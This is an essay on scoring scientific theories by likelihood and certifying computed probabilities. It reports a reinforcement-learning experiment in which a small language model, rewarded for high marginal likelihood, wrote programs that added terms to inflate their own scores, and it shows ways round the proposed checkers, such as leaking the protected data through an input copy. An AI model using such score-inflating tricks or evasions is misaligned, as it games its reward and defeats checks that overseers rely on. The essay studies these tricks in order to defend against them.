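The last program computes the probability of each outcome from the outcome itself and adds nothing to the score. It converts the recorded 0 or 1 to log-odds, divides by a positive number and converts the result back to a probability. The log-odds of 1 are infinite and remain infinite after the division, so an outcome of 1 gets probability 1. An outcome of 0 also gets probability 1, for the same reason. Every data set therefore has a likelihood of 1, and the eight likelihoods add up to 8.

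### Counting the data twice

Double counting is easy to do by accident, and whether it pays depends on the data. Suppose an instrument's readings have a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and a program observes one reading twice. Its likelihood is the square of the normal density, and the integral over all possible readings is

∫ N(y; μ, σ)² dy = 1 / (2σ√π).

For σ = 1 this is 0.28, so double counting lowers the score on average. For σ = 0.1 it is 2.82. With 100 independent readings, the total would be 2.82¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁵.

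The total also depends on the units. An error of one centimetre gives a total of 0.28 if the program records the distance in centimetres and 28 if it uses metres. An AI system rewarded for high likelihoods would gain from double counting only if the program used metres, even though the instrument and the theory are the same.

With seeds, double counting can't raise the likelihood, because squaring a probability never makes it larger. Double counting is still hacking under Karwowski and colleagues' definition, because the total probability is no longer 1.

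### What the trained model wrote

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. At each training step, the model wrote 800 programs. The reward for each working program was its log marginal likelihood on the training data, as estimated by sequential Monte Carlo. The instructions listed `pm.Potential`, PyMC's scoring operation, among the constructs the model could use.

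Karwowski and colleagues ran the experiment twice, for 29 and 28 steps. Every five steps, they computed M for five to ten programs by going through all eight data sets. By step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run was not normalised. A normalised program for yes-or-no data cannot have a log score above zero, but the highest rewards ranged from 7 to 20, the experiment's cap. Every program with a reward above 3 had added something to its own score.

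| Term added to the log score | Effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, 9.21 | Multiplies every likelihood by 10,000 | 8.39 |
| −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶), named "bias_prior" | Adds more as p gets smaller, and about 69 at p = 0.001 | 20 (the cap) |
| 10 if p is close to 1/2, otherwise −1000 | Favours a narrow range of p | 5.36 |
| log(d + 1), where d is the number of observations | Adds 1.39 for three observations | −0.51 |

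The last row shows why a simple alarm for impossible scores isn't enough. That program cheated and still scored below zero.

These runs show that a language model will produce such programs, but they are weaker evidence that training makes it produce more of them. In the two runs, 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs used `pm.Potential`. Karwowski and colleagues compare this with an exploit rate of 0.8% across seven untrained models, but Qwen3-4B wasn't one of the seven. One exploit also appears in the batch numbered step 0, before training could have changed the model much. Only 106 of about 34,600 valid programs earned a reward above zero.

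In a second experiment, a larger model wrote regression programs in Stan. One program added the sum of its squared prediction errors to its score, so a worse fit raised the score. It received a reward of 1,842, compared with an average of about −3. But the model did not learn this trick during training. It settled on a small set of ordinary programs, and the rate of hacking showed no clear trend.

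### Rules that keep the total at 1

Computing M by brute force takes eight likelihoods for three seeds, 1,024 for ten, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Karwowski and colleagues instead define a small language in which every program is normalised. It differs from an ordinary probabilistic language in three ways:

- A program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it. After that, the program may treat the value like any other number.
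- There is no scoring operation.
- A program can mix two distributions, with weights that add up to 1, but can't simply add their densities together.

A program may choose between two branches, but the choice cannot depend on data the program hasn't yet observed, and both branches must observe the same data points.

The proof that these rules work goes through a program piece by piece. If a program observes y₁ and then observes y₂ from a distribution that may depend on y₁, its likelihood is q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁). For any y₁, the second factor sums to 1 over y₂, which leaves q(y₁), and that sums to 1 over y₁. If the program also draws an unknown rate, the total is 1 for each possible rate, so the average over rates is also 1. The sum and the average can be taken in either order because the program's meaning is an s-finite kernel.

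Each rule is needed for a step of this argument. If the program observed y₂ twice, the inner sum would contain squares. If it could read y₂ before choosing the distribution for y₂, as in the program whose total was 8, the terms of the sum would come from different distributions.

A checker for these rules works much like a proof kernel. It reads the program once and applies one rule to each construct, without running the program or seeing any data. The program needs no separate certificate. But the theorem is about an idealised language with exact real numbers and no recursion.

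### SafeStan and SafePyMC

SafeStan applies similar rules to Stan programs. The user names the data variables to protect, and the compiler rejects any program that observes one of them more than once, uses it before observing it, or changes the score directly. Each unknown parameter must also have exactly one prior, from Stan's built-in distributions.

SafeStan would reject the Stan version of theory B shown earlier because that program observes the seeds one at a time in a loop. Replacing the loop with `seeds ~ bernoulli(rate);` fixes this without changing the model. *SafeStan (SStan) for stanc3* describes the rules as deliberately conservative and notes that they may reject some valid programs. It also lists a larger gap: the compiler does not yet output a trusted log-likelihood, so a user can learn that a program is normalised but still has to get the score elsewhere.

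SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model after Python has built it, and rejects it if it contains scoring terms or unrestricted custom densities, or doesn't observe the data supplied. Karwowski and colleagues tested it on 20 exploits from the training runs and one honest program, and it classified all 21 correctly. The test was weak because they had picked the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, where `pm.Potential` was the usual method, so banning that one operation was enough to pass. As described, SafePyMC's rules seem to allow the program that computed each probability from the outcome. Python also lets a program alter almost anything while it runs, so no check of this kind can be complete.

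The evidence for SafeStan under training pressure is also weak. In a 12-step run, a lightweight version of the checker screened programs after a tool had translated them from PyMC to Stan. The screening penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`. A separate audit found no unnormalised programs among 218 from the screened run, compared with 11 among 961 from runs without screening. If screening had no effect, a sample of 218 would still contain no unnormalised programs about 8% of the time. The abstract's statement that SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure is therefore stronger than these figures support, and the theorem is a better reason to trust the approach.

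### Legitimate models that the rules exclude

To estimate what share of Stan models SafeStan can express, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 models from tutorials, textbooks, conference talks and model databases, and asked a language model to translate each one. It left 315 unchanged and adapted another 406 with small mechanical edits, so 62% were compatible. The researchers ran these against the originals to confirm that the results matched. The true figure may be higher, because the only evidence that the other 442 are incompatible is the language model's judgment that a faithful translation was impossible.

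The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was an improper prior, such as one that treats every real number as equally plausible. Such a prior has infinite total mass. The model can still have a sensible posterior, but it has no valid marginal likelihood, so a checker that compares theories is right to reject it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using a very wide proper prior instead. That works well for estimating a parameter, but it makes the comparison between theories depend on an arbitrary choice of width. Once a prior is much wider than the range the data support, making it 100 times wider barely changes the posterior but divides the marginal likelihood by about 100.

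Another 40 models used mixtures hand-coded with the scoring operation. A built-in mixture command would solve this, and the two changes together are projected to raise coverage to 79.5%.

Many of the remaining models are standard scientific tools. In a survival study, for example, some patients are still alive when the study ends. Such a patient's likelihood is the probability of surviving at least that long, and Stan users often add it to the score by hand. Models that estimate animal populations by recapturing marked animals, and models with hidden states that change over time, have similar problems. These models can be correctly normalised, but SafeStan rejects them because it can't check whether a hand-written term inflates the likelihood. Accepting them would require either more built-in distributions or a proof for each term.

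### A normalised program is a bet

Normalisation matters because it gives every theory the same budget. Writing a normalised program before the data arrive is in effect spreading one dollar over all possible data sets, in proportion to their probabilities under the program. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds according to a rival theory. If the program gives the observed data a probability of q(y) and the rival gives it p(y), the bet pays q(y)/p(y) dollars, which is the likelihood ratio. On the gardener's tray, betting a dollar on theory B at theory A's odds would have returned 1024/1320 dollars, or about 78 cents. Adding `score(10000)` is like placing $10,000 of bets for one dollar.

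With equal budgets, no theory can beat the truth on average. If p is the true distribution, the average advantage of q in log score is

Σ p(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ Σ p(y) (q(y)/p(y) − 1) = Σ q(y) − 1 = 0.

This is Gibbs' inequality. The first step uses log x ≤ x − 1, and the last uses normalisation. If q's total were M instead of 1, its average advantage could be as large as log M, which is 9.21 for the constant in the table above. For normalised programs, a higher average log score always means a distribution closer to the truth in relative entropy, so rewarding an AI system for log score at least gives it the right objective.

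A false theory q can give a single data set y a higher probability than the true theory p does, but rarely a much higher one. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives the argument. When p is true, the expected value of q(y)/p(y) is Σ q(y), which is 1. A ratio that is never negative and averages 1 can't reach 20 more than one time in 20, because those cases alone would push the average above 1.

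Ville's inequality extends this to data that arrive over time: the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is still at most 1/20. The gardener can check the ratio after every seed and stop whenever it looks impressive. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, although *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

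The bound is often loose. If theory A is true, theory B's ratio against it reaches 20 within ten seeds only if the first eight seeds all germinate or all fail, which has a probability of 1/128. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how someone who commits to a maximum number of observations can use a threshold below 20 and keep the same guarantee.

A likelihood ratio of this kind is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the theory being tested is true. A large e-value is evidence against that theory, but not always for its rival. Chugg and colleagues give the example of compressing a supposedly random string of bits with the program zip. The lengths of the compressed files define a distribution whose total is at most 1, so if zip shortens the string by 20 bits, the ratio against fair coin flips is 2²⁰, or about a million.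 The string is almost certainly not random, but this doesn't show that zip describes how it arose.

### Scoring forecasts as they arrive

Theory B's marginal likelihood is also the product of the probabilities it gives each outcome, based on the outcomes before it. After n seeds, of which s have germinated, theory B gives the next seed a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of germinating. If the seven successes came first, the probabilities of the observed outcomes are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8 for the successes, then 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11 for the failures. Their product is 1/1320, and any other order gives the same result.

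The statistician Philip Dawid built a general approach on this idea, called prequential because it is both predictive and sequential. *Prequential probability* (2009) states his prequential principle that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the strategy behind the forecasts. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) illustrates this with 2,820 weather forecasts made in Chicago in the 1970s. The stated probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies, so we can see that the forecasts were good without knowing the forecaster's method. Dawid calls the principle "rather vague" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023).

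SafeStan's rules for data resemble the conditions for prequential scoring. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that this approach predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses the future to predict the past. SafeStan likewise requires a program to observe each protected variable once, before using it for anything else.

If the principle is right, though, an opaque scorer can make the same bets as an explicit program. A neural network that gives each seed a 64% chance of germinating and a 36% chance of failing has made a normalised forecast, which anyone can confirm by adding the two numbers. If the network commits to each forecast before the outcome is known, Gibbs' and Ville's inequalities apply in full. Checking the program's text is more useful when the data already exist, because then nobody can observe that each forecast was made before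 its outcome.

### What a normalised program can still get wrong

A normalised program can still be false or trivial. Theory B treats the seeds as independent once the rate is fixed, so it would be false if a fungus were spreading from seed to seed, but it would still pass the check. Theory A, which treats every seed as a coin flip, would pass for any yes-or-no data in any science.

The most serious problem is that the program's author may already have seen the data. After looking at the tray, an AI system could submit a program that gives the observed sequence a probability of 1 and every other sequence 0. This program is normalised and has a log score of zero, the highest possible. A prior that favours short programs, as Bengio suggested, helps because writing out ten outcomes takes about ten bits. This lowers the program's prior probability by a factor of about 1,024, which roughly cancels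 its likelihood advantage over theory A. A subtler program might set the rate to 0.7, which takes only a few extra bits and raises the likelihood from 1/1320 to 1/450.

Data can also leak in through the inputs. SafeStan lets a program use unprotected variables freely as predictors, as any regression must. If one of them is a copy of the protected data, the program can predict each reading from its own copy with a tiny error. The resulting distribution is normalised for every possible value of the copy, so it satisfies the rules. An example in the instructions for Karwowski and colleagues' translation study adds such a copy to a model's inputs. The copy is harmless there because the likelihood never uses it, but the checker would also have accepted a version that did. Only someone who knew where each input came from could have detected the leak.

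## Can a computed probability carry a certificate?

The software that computes a program's marginal likelihood may be large, heavily optimised and wrong. If each number came with a certificate, it could be checked without relying on how the software works. A certifying algorithm is a program that outputs evidence for its answers.

### Answers that come with evidence

Suppose a seed merchant guarantees only that three seeds in a tray of ten fail on average. How high could the probability be that six or more fail? This is a linear program: a computer has to choose eleven probabilities, one for each possible number of failures, that add up to 1, give an average of three, and put as much weight as possible on six or more. The answer is 1/2, and two short pieces of evidence prove it:

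- A tray with no failures half the time and six failures the other half has an average of three, so 1/2 is possible.
- In any tray, the number of failures divided by six is at least 1 if six or more seeds fail, and is never negative. The probability of six or more failures therefore can't exceed the average of that quantity, which is 3/6.

The multiplier 1/6 solves the dual program. Whenever a linear program has an optimal solution, a dual solution proves that solution optimal, so nobody has to trust the solver. The argument in this example is Markov's inequality, which bounds probabilities.

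Logic has similar certificates. A SAT solver takes a formula made of clauses, such as "a or not b", and looks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. If it finds some, anyone can substitute them and check. If none exist, modern solvers can output a proof of that too. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced a widely used proof format, LRAT, in which each new clause comes with the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives an example with six clauses:

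1. a or b or c
2. a or b or not c
3. a or not b
4. not a or b
5. not a or not b or c
6. not a or not b or not c

The proof adds five more.

| New clause | Follows from |
|---|---|
| 7. a or b | 1 and 2 |
| 8. a | 7 and 3 |
| 9. not a or not b | 5 and 6 |
| 10. not a | 9 and 4 |
| 11. contradiction | 8 and 10 |

To check clause 8, suppose a is false. Clause 7 then makes b true, which makes clause 3 false, so a must be true. Each line lists the clauses to use, so the checker doesn't have to search.

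These proofs can be enormous. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, studied ways to split the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c². They found such a split for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second. They also proved that no such split exists for the numbers up to 7,825. That proof took 800 processor cores about two days to produce and filled almost 200 terabytes.

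*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that a formally verified checker confirmed a more detailed, 389-terabyte version of the proof. Checking took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as solving, but never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. Szeider's newer tool reads a proof while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store it. The tool imported 174 terabytes of certificates for another problem into Lean. Compiled code does the checking, so the trusted base includes Lean's compiler and runtime as well as its kernel.

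### Why probabilities are harder

A probabilistic program can encode any formula of this kind by flipping a fair coin for each variable and observing that the formula is true. With n variables, the program's marginal likelihood is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it exactly means counting solutions. Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P, and the hardest of them are probably much harder than finding one solution.

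In 1990 Gregory Cooper used a similar encoding to prove that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which link variables through tables of conditional probabilities. Later work showed that it is #P-hard. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that even approximate counting is intractable for many restricted kinds of formula. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, describes a 1993 proof by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard. This holds even when the allowed absolute error is just below 1/2, although always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Random sampling can't solve the problem efficiently either, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

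These results rule out a fast method that works for every theory, but not fast methods for the theories scientists use. Dagum and Luby's *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997) gives a fast randomised method for networks whose conditional probabilities are not too extreme. Huggins concludes that near-certain links make inference hard, because they let a network encode a hard formula. A program's structure can also help. The system Dice computes exact answers for some programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables, according to *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022).

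Even when a likelihood is hard to compute, some bounds on it are easy to certify. In the coin-flipping program, one solution to the formula proves that the marginal likelihood is at least 1/2ⁿ. Proving that it is below 1/2ⁿ means proving that the formula has no solution, which may take a very long proof, like the one for Pythagorean triples. If every true upper bound had a short certificate, every formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none, and most complexity theorists believe that some of these formulas have no short proof.

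This asymmetry partly suits a checker of scientific theories. To get credit for a theory, an AI system has to show that the theory's likelihood is high, so a lower bound is enough, and supporters of a rival theory can submit their own bound. But this would favour theories that are easy to calculate with, the same bias that Bengio and colleagues accept in Scientist AI. Bounding a posterior probability also requires upper bounds, because the calculation divides one theory's share by the total.

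You also can't tell from an MCMC sampler's output whether it has converged. In 2011 Nayantara Bhatnagar, Andrej Bogdanov and Elchanan Mossel studied samplers that are guaranteed to converge reasonably fast from every starting point. They asked whether such a sampler is close to its target after t steps, or still far from it after some fixed multiple of t. Telling these cases apart is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, so short certificates of convergence probably don't exist in general. The problem is even harder without the guarantee of fast convergence.

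Mathematicians can still prove how fast a particular sampler converges. Users can also run several copies from different starting points. If the copies disagree, at least one hasn't converged, but agreement proves little because they may all have missed the same region.

### Exact arithmetic

Theory B's marginal likelihood has a short certificate. Integrating a function can take ingenuity, but checking the result only takes differentiation. The AI system submits

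F(r) = r⁸/8 − r⁹/3 + 3r¹⁰/10 − r¹¹/11

and the checker differentiates it to get r⁷ − 3r⁸ + 3r⁹ − r¹⁰, which is r⁷(1 − r)³ multiplied out. Since F(0) is 0, the integral from 0 to 1 is F(1):

1/8 − 1/3 + 3/10 − 1/11 = (165 − 440 + 396 − 120) / 1320 = 1/1320

Exact methods also handle some larger programs. *Weighted Automata for Exact Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2025) represents distributions as graphs with weighted edges, and computes the total mass of one example program as 9/40 + 1/20 = 11/40. *Exact Bayesian Inference for Loopy Probabilistic Programs using Generating Functions* (Klinkenberg, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2024) uses power series whose coefficients are the probabilities. An infinite series often has a short formula, so this method can handle loops with no maximum number of iterations, but the user must supply an invariant for each loop.

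One of their examples is a telephone operator who doesn't know whether it is a weekday. Calls average six an hour on weekdays and two at weekends, and five have arrived in the last hour. The probability that it is a weekday is exactly 1215 / (1215 + 2e⁴), or about 0.918. This number is irrational, but a checker can use the bounds 54 < e⁴ < 55 to confirm that the probability lies between 0.916 and 0.919.

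### Certified counting

A theory with 100 yes-or-no unknowns has about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to list. Knowledge compilers avoid listing them by rewriting a formula as a circuit that makes counting easy. For example, suppose "x or y" means that at least one of two seeds germinates. Adding the two probabilities would double-count the case where both germinate, so a compiler rewrites the statement as "x, or (not x and y)". These two alternatives can't both be true, so their probabilities add. "Not x" and "y" share no variables, so their probabilities multiply. Under theory A, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The same two rules work in circuits with millions of parts.

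Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, designed a certificate for this process. It lets a checker confirm three things:

- The circuit satisfies the conditions for adding and multiplying.
- Every solution of the formula satisfies the circuit.
- Every solution of the circuit satisfies the formula.

The probability then follows by exact arithmetic. In one case the answer had 260,909 digits.

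Bryant and colleagues tested their tools on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. The compiler finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and the tools fully verified 111 of those results. Generating and checking the certificate typically took 12.5 times as long as compiling the formula. For seven more formulas, the tools could show only that every solution of the circuit satisfies the formula. If the circuit also meets the conditions for counting, its count is a lower bound on the formula's count.

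Counting needs stricter proof rules than satisfiability. A SAT proof may add a clause that excludes some solutions, provided at least one remains. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier certificate system for counting also allowed such clauses. Over the variables a, b and c, the formula "a or c" has six solutions. Adding the clause "b or not c" leaves four, so a malicious compiler could have given a wrong count that the checker accepted.

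In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) turn such certificates into Lean theorems. Their largest result counts the 8-by-8 Latin squares, which are grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The total is 108,776,032,459,082,956,800. The proof combines 737 separate counts, with 7.9 terabytes of certificates, and took Lean about 90 hours.

Their tool also produced theorems for 96 of the 180 competition formulas. During these tests they found that an unverified checker from the earlier project had reported the wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates. Changing one line of code fixed the checker. As with Szeider's SAT tool, the theorems depend on Lean's compiler and its runtime, where the overflowing-counter bug occurred.

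These tools give exact counts, but a separate system, ApproxMCCert, certifies approximate counts. All of them need a finite set of yes-or-no variables, so, like Zar, they could handle only a rounded version of theory B.

### Guaranteed bounds

We can handle a continuous unknown by dividing its range into pieces. For theory B, we divide the range of germination rates into ten equal pieces and find the smallest and largest values of r⁷(1 − r)³ in each. Multiplying these values by the width of the pieces and adding up each set shows that the marginal likelihood is between 1/1866 and 1/1020. The upper bound is slightly too high to prove that theory A, with a likelihood of 1/1024, scores higher. Twenty pieces lower it to 1/1151, which is low enough. A thousand pieces give bounds of 1/1324 and 1/1316.

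Beutner and colleagues automated a more general version of this method in a tool called GuBPI. In their main example, a pedestrian gets lost on a long road, up to 3 km from home, and walks random distances in either direction until reaching home. A step counter shows the pedestrian walked about 1.1 km. The task is to infer how far from home the walk began. Two standard sampling methods gave clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds that proved one answer wrong. A statistical test of the faulty sampler was still inconclusive after 32 hours.

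The computation this method requires grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, since dividing each of 20 unknowns into ten pieces makes 10²⁰ boxes. For one type of model, GuBPI's running time rose from 39 seconds in one dimension to four hours in two.

GuBPI's bounds are also only as reliable as its code. On three benchmark questions, they contradicted the supposedly guaranteed bounds from an earlier tool. For one question, the earlier tool put the probability between 0.55 and 0.57, while GuBPI put it between 0.0003 and 0.0004. A simulation with a million samples supported GuBPI. A tool could reduce the need to trust its code by outputting its list of boxes and their bounds for a small checker to check.

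Loops need another technique, because a program with a loop may have infinitely many possible runs. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, use a puzzle by Mossel in which someone throws a die until it shows a six, and every throw happens to be even. The probability that this happens within five throws is about 0.249. The probability that the first five throws are all twos and fours is 1/243, so longer runs can add at most that much. The total probability is therefore between 0.248 and 0.254, and the exact value is 1/4.

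This argument can't bound the average number of throws, because the unfinished runs could be arbitrarily long. For averages, Zaiser and colleagues look for a bound that shrinks by a fixed factor with each pass through the loop. Such a bound doesn't always exist, and finding one can be too slow for very large programs. Their method covers only discrete programs. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends certificates to the posterior probability that a program's entire run has some property, such as staying within safe limits.

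### Bounds from random samples

With many unknowns, scientists usually rely on random sampling, which can also support a lower bound. In importance sampling, an AI system supplies a proposal, a distribution that concentrates on promising parameter values. The checker draws values from the proposal and, for each one, computes the prior density times the likelihood, divided by the proposal's density. If the proposal covers every value that matters, the average over many draws is an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood, meaning that its expected value equals the marginal likelihood. If the proposal misses some of those values, the expected value is too low, which is safe for a lower bound.

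A good proposal can be hard to find, but the checker only has to sample from it. The ideal proposal for theory B is the posterior, with density 1320 r⁷(1 − r)³, because every draw then gives exactly 1/1320.

A bad proposal is unlikely to inflate the estimate by much. By Markov's inequality, the estimate has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20 times its expected value, the marginal likelihood. So, with 95% confidence, the log marginal likelihood is above the log of the estimate minus ln 20 (about 3 nats). This margin does not depend on the number of observations.

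For the gardener's tray, where the two theories' log scores differ by only 0.25, a penalty of 3 nats makes the comparison useless. For the larger tray, where 70 of 100 seeds germinated, theory B's advantage was about 427 to 1. An accurate estimate would still certify about 21 to 1 after the penalty, because theory A's likelihood is known exactly.

Repeating the procedure can reduce the penalty. The chance that three independent estimates all reach e times the true value is at most 1/e³, which is just under 5%, so a checker that uses the lowest of the three needs to subtract only 1 nat.

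As with Pollack's random proofs, the checker has to choose the random numbers itself. There is also no matching upper bound. If the proposal rarely samples a narrow region where the theory fits very well, most estimates will be far too low.

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Roger Grosse, Zoubin Ghahramani and Ryan Adams introduced in 2015, bounds the marginal likelihood from above and below. It moves samples from the prior to the posterior in small steps, which gives an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood. It also runs the process backwards from the posterior, which gives an unbiased estimate of the reciprocal. Applying Markov's inequality to this second estimate gives the upper bound.

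The backward run has to start from an exact draw from the posterior. For most theories, people can get one only by simulating the data. For example, someone could draw a germination rate of 0.64 from theory B's prior and simulate ten seeds at that rate. For those simulated seeds, 0.64 is an exact draw from the posterior. Real data don't come with a known rate, so although the method can measure an inference program's accuracy on simulated data, it usually can't certify an upper bound for real data.

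### The sum-check protocol

A checker can also verify a huge sum by exchanging a few messages with the system that computed it. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol for this around 1990. The polynomial x + y − xy expresses "x or y", because it equals 1 if at least one of the bits is 1, and 0 if both are 0. Its values over the four combinations add up to 3, and dividing by 4 gives the probability of 3/4 for the two seeds.

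Suppose an AI system claims that the total is 3.

1. The system adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as a variable. It sends the result, x + 1. The checker confirms that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The polynomial x + 1 gives 6, so the system now has to show that 5 + y − 5y adds up to 6 over y = 0 and y = 1.
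3. The system sends 5 − 4y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7. The polynomial 5 − 4y gives −23. The checker calculates the original expression directly, 5 + 7 − 35, and also gets −23, so it accepts.

If the system falsely claims a total of 4, it can't send x + 1 in the first step. It might send 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. But two different straight lines cross at most once, and these cross at x = 0. If the checker picks x = 5, the system has to defend a total of 11 when the correct one is 6. It can send another false line, but again at most one choice of y would hide the error. In practice the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, and the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/p. For a prime near 2⁶¹, this is less than one in 10¹⁸.

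The protocol saves no work with two bits. With 100 bits, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. The system still has to compute the sum, which may take exponential time. The protocol can verify exact counts that may have no short written certificate, because the checker chooses random numbers and accepts a tiny chance of error.

A transcript of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, because the system might have known the random numbers in advance. The Fiat–Shamir method solves this by computing each random number from the earlier messages with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output is practically impossible to control. Anyone can then check the transcript, provided the hash function is secure.

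### Proofs that a neural network ran

Cryptographers use similar methods to prove that a neural network ran correctly. The network's owner publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The proof shows that the network with those weights produced a particular output from a particular input. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proofs for language models with 13 billion parameters. Each proof took less than 15 minutes to generate and was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

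If the gardener's explanation trace came with such a proof, it would show that the stated network produced the 0.71 and that nobody altered the number afterwards, but not that 0.71 is close to the correct posterior. A network with random weights could produce an equally valid proof for whatever probability it returned.

Proving that a computation took place is more useful when its result already has a guarantee. For example, the computation could be importance sampling that uses random numbers from a public source nobody could predict when the owner committed to the program. A proof would then let people accept the 95% lower bound without repeating the sampling. Similarly, if a network's owner committed to its weights before the gardener sowed the seeds, a proof of its forecasts would certify its log score while keeping the weights secret.

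## What if a science has a simulator but no likelihood formula?

The certificates described so far start from a theory that, like theory B, gives an explicit probability for the data once its unknown quantities have values. Many scientific theories are instead simulators, programs that generate artificial data but need not give the probability of any data set. For example, epidemiologists may be able to simulate thousands of outbreaks but not calculate the probability of the real one.

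Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, trace the problem to the random choices a simulator makes on the way to its output. Different sequences of choices, or paths, can produce the same data, and the likelihood is their total probability:

p(data) = Σ p(data, path)

The sum covers every hidden path and becomes an integral if the choices are continuous. The likelihood does exist, as *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) notes, even though researchers often call methods for such theories "likelihood-free". Usually nobody can calculate that likelihood.

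### A billion paths to 31 bins

In a Galton board, a ball falls through rows of nails, bounces left or right at each row, and lands in a bin. With 30 rows there are 31 bins and 2³⁰ paths, or about 1.07 billion. If every nail sends the ball right with the same probability p, all the paths to a given bin are equally likely, so a formula for the bin's probability only has to count them. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that the binomial coefficient counts these paths. The middle bin has 155,117,520 paths, and its probability is 14.4% when p is 1/2.

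Brehmer, Louppe and colleagues (2018), in *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference*, made the chance of bouncing left depend on the nail's position and an unknown parameter. Paths to the same bin then have different probabilities, so the binomial formula no longer works. They write that computing the distribution requires an explicit sum over paths, which becomes intractable as the board grows.

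That is true if a computer adds up the paths one at a time, but dynamic programming avoids this. It works down the board and finds the chance that the ball reaches each nail. A ball can arrive only from the two nails above, so the program multiplies the chance of reaching each of those nails by the chance that the ball then bounces the right way, and adds the two products. A board with 30 rows has 465 nails, so a small checker could easily compute the exact probability of every bin itself, with fewer than a thousand multiplications.

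The shortcut works because the ball's future depends only on its current position. If the ball picked up spin, so that each bounce depended on all the earlier ones, the calculation would have to track each history separately, and by the last row there would be more than 500 million.

Similar problems arise in several sciences:

- **Epidemics.** In a population of 100, each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. If everyone mixes equally, only the three totals matter, and they have 5,151 possible combinations. If the disease spreads through a network of households and workplaces, the calculation has to track which people are infected, and there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.
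- **Population genetics.** The hidden path is the family history that connects the sampled genomes. Going back in time, lineages merge in pairs at common ancestors. Ten genomes can merge in about 2.6 billion different orders and twenty in about 6 × 10²⁹, even before anyone considers when the mergers happened.
- **Particle physics.** At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), simulators follow each collision through a shower of secondary particles and into the detector. Cranmer and colleagues report that simulating the detector can involve billions of hidden variables.

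### Matching simulated data to real data

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) avoids the sum by trial and error. A computer draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator with them, and keeps the values if the simulated data are close enough to the real data. Zar handles observations the same way, except that it requires an exact match. About one run of theory B in 1,320 would reproduce the gardener's tray exactly.

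With continuous data, an exact match has probability zero, so ABC needs a tolerance. Even with discrete data, exact matches soon become too rare to wait for, so users usually compare summaries. If the gardener compares only the number of seeds that germinated, the acceptance rate rises from 1/1320 to 1/11, with no loss of information about the germination rate. If the gardener also accepts counts of six or eight, the acceptance rate rises to 3/11, but the probability that the germination rate is above 1/2 comes out at 86% instead of 89%.

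A summary that keeps all the information needed to estimate a parameter can still omit the evidence that distinguishes two theories. Under theory B, the number of germinated seeds contains all the tray's information about the rate. But if a fungus is spreading from seed to seed, the failures will tend to cluster, and the total doesn't show clustering.

A checker can rerun an ABC calculation with its own random numbers. With 10,000 runs of theory B, it could estimate the 3/11 to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The result is a sound estimate of the probability of a vaguer observation, "six to eight seeds germinated". Every theory must use the same summary and tolerance, because otherwise an author could raise a theory's score just by choosing a wider tolerance.

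### Fitting a formula to the simulator

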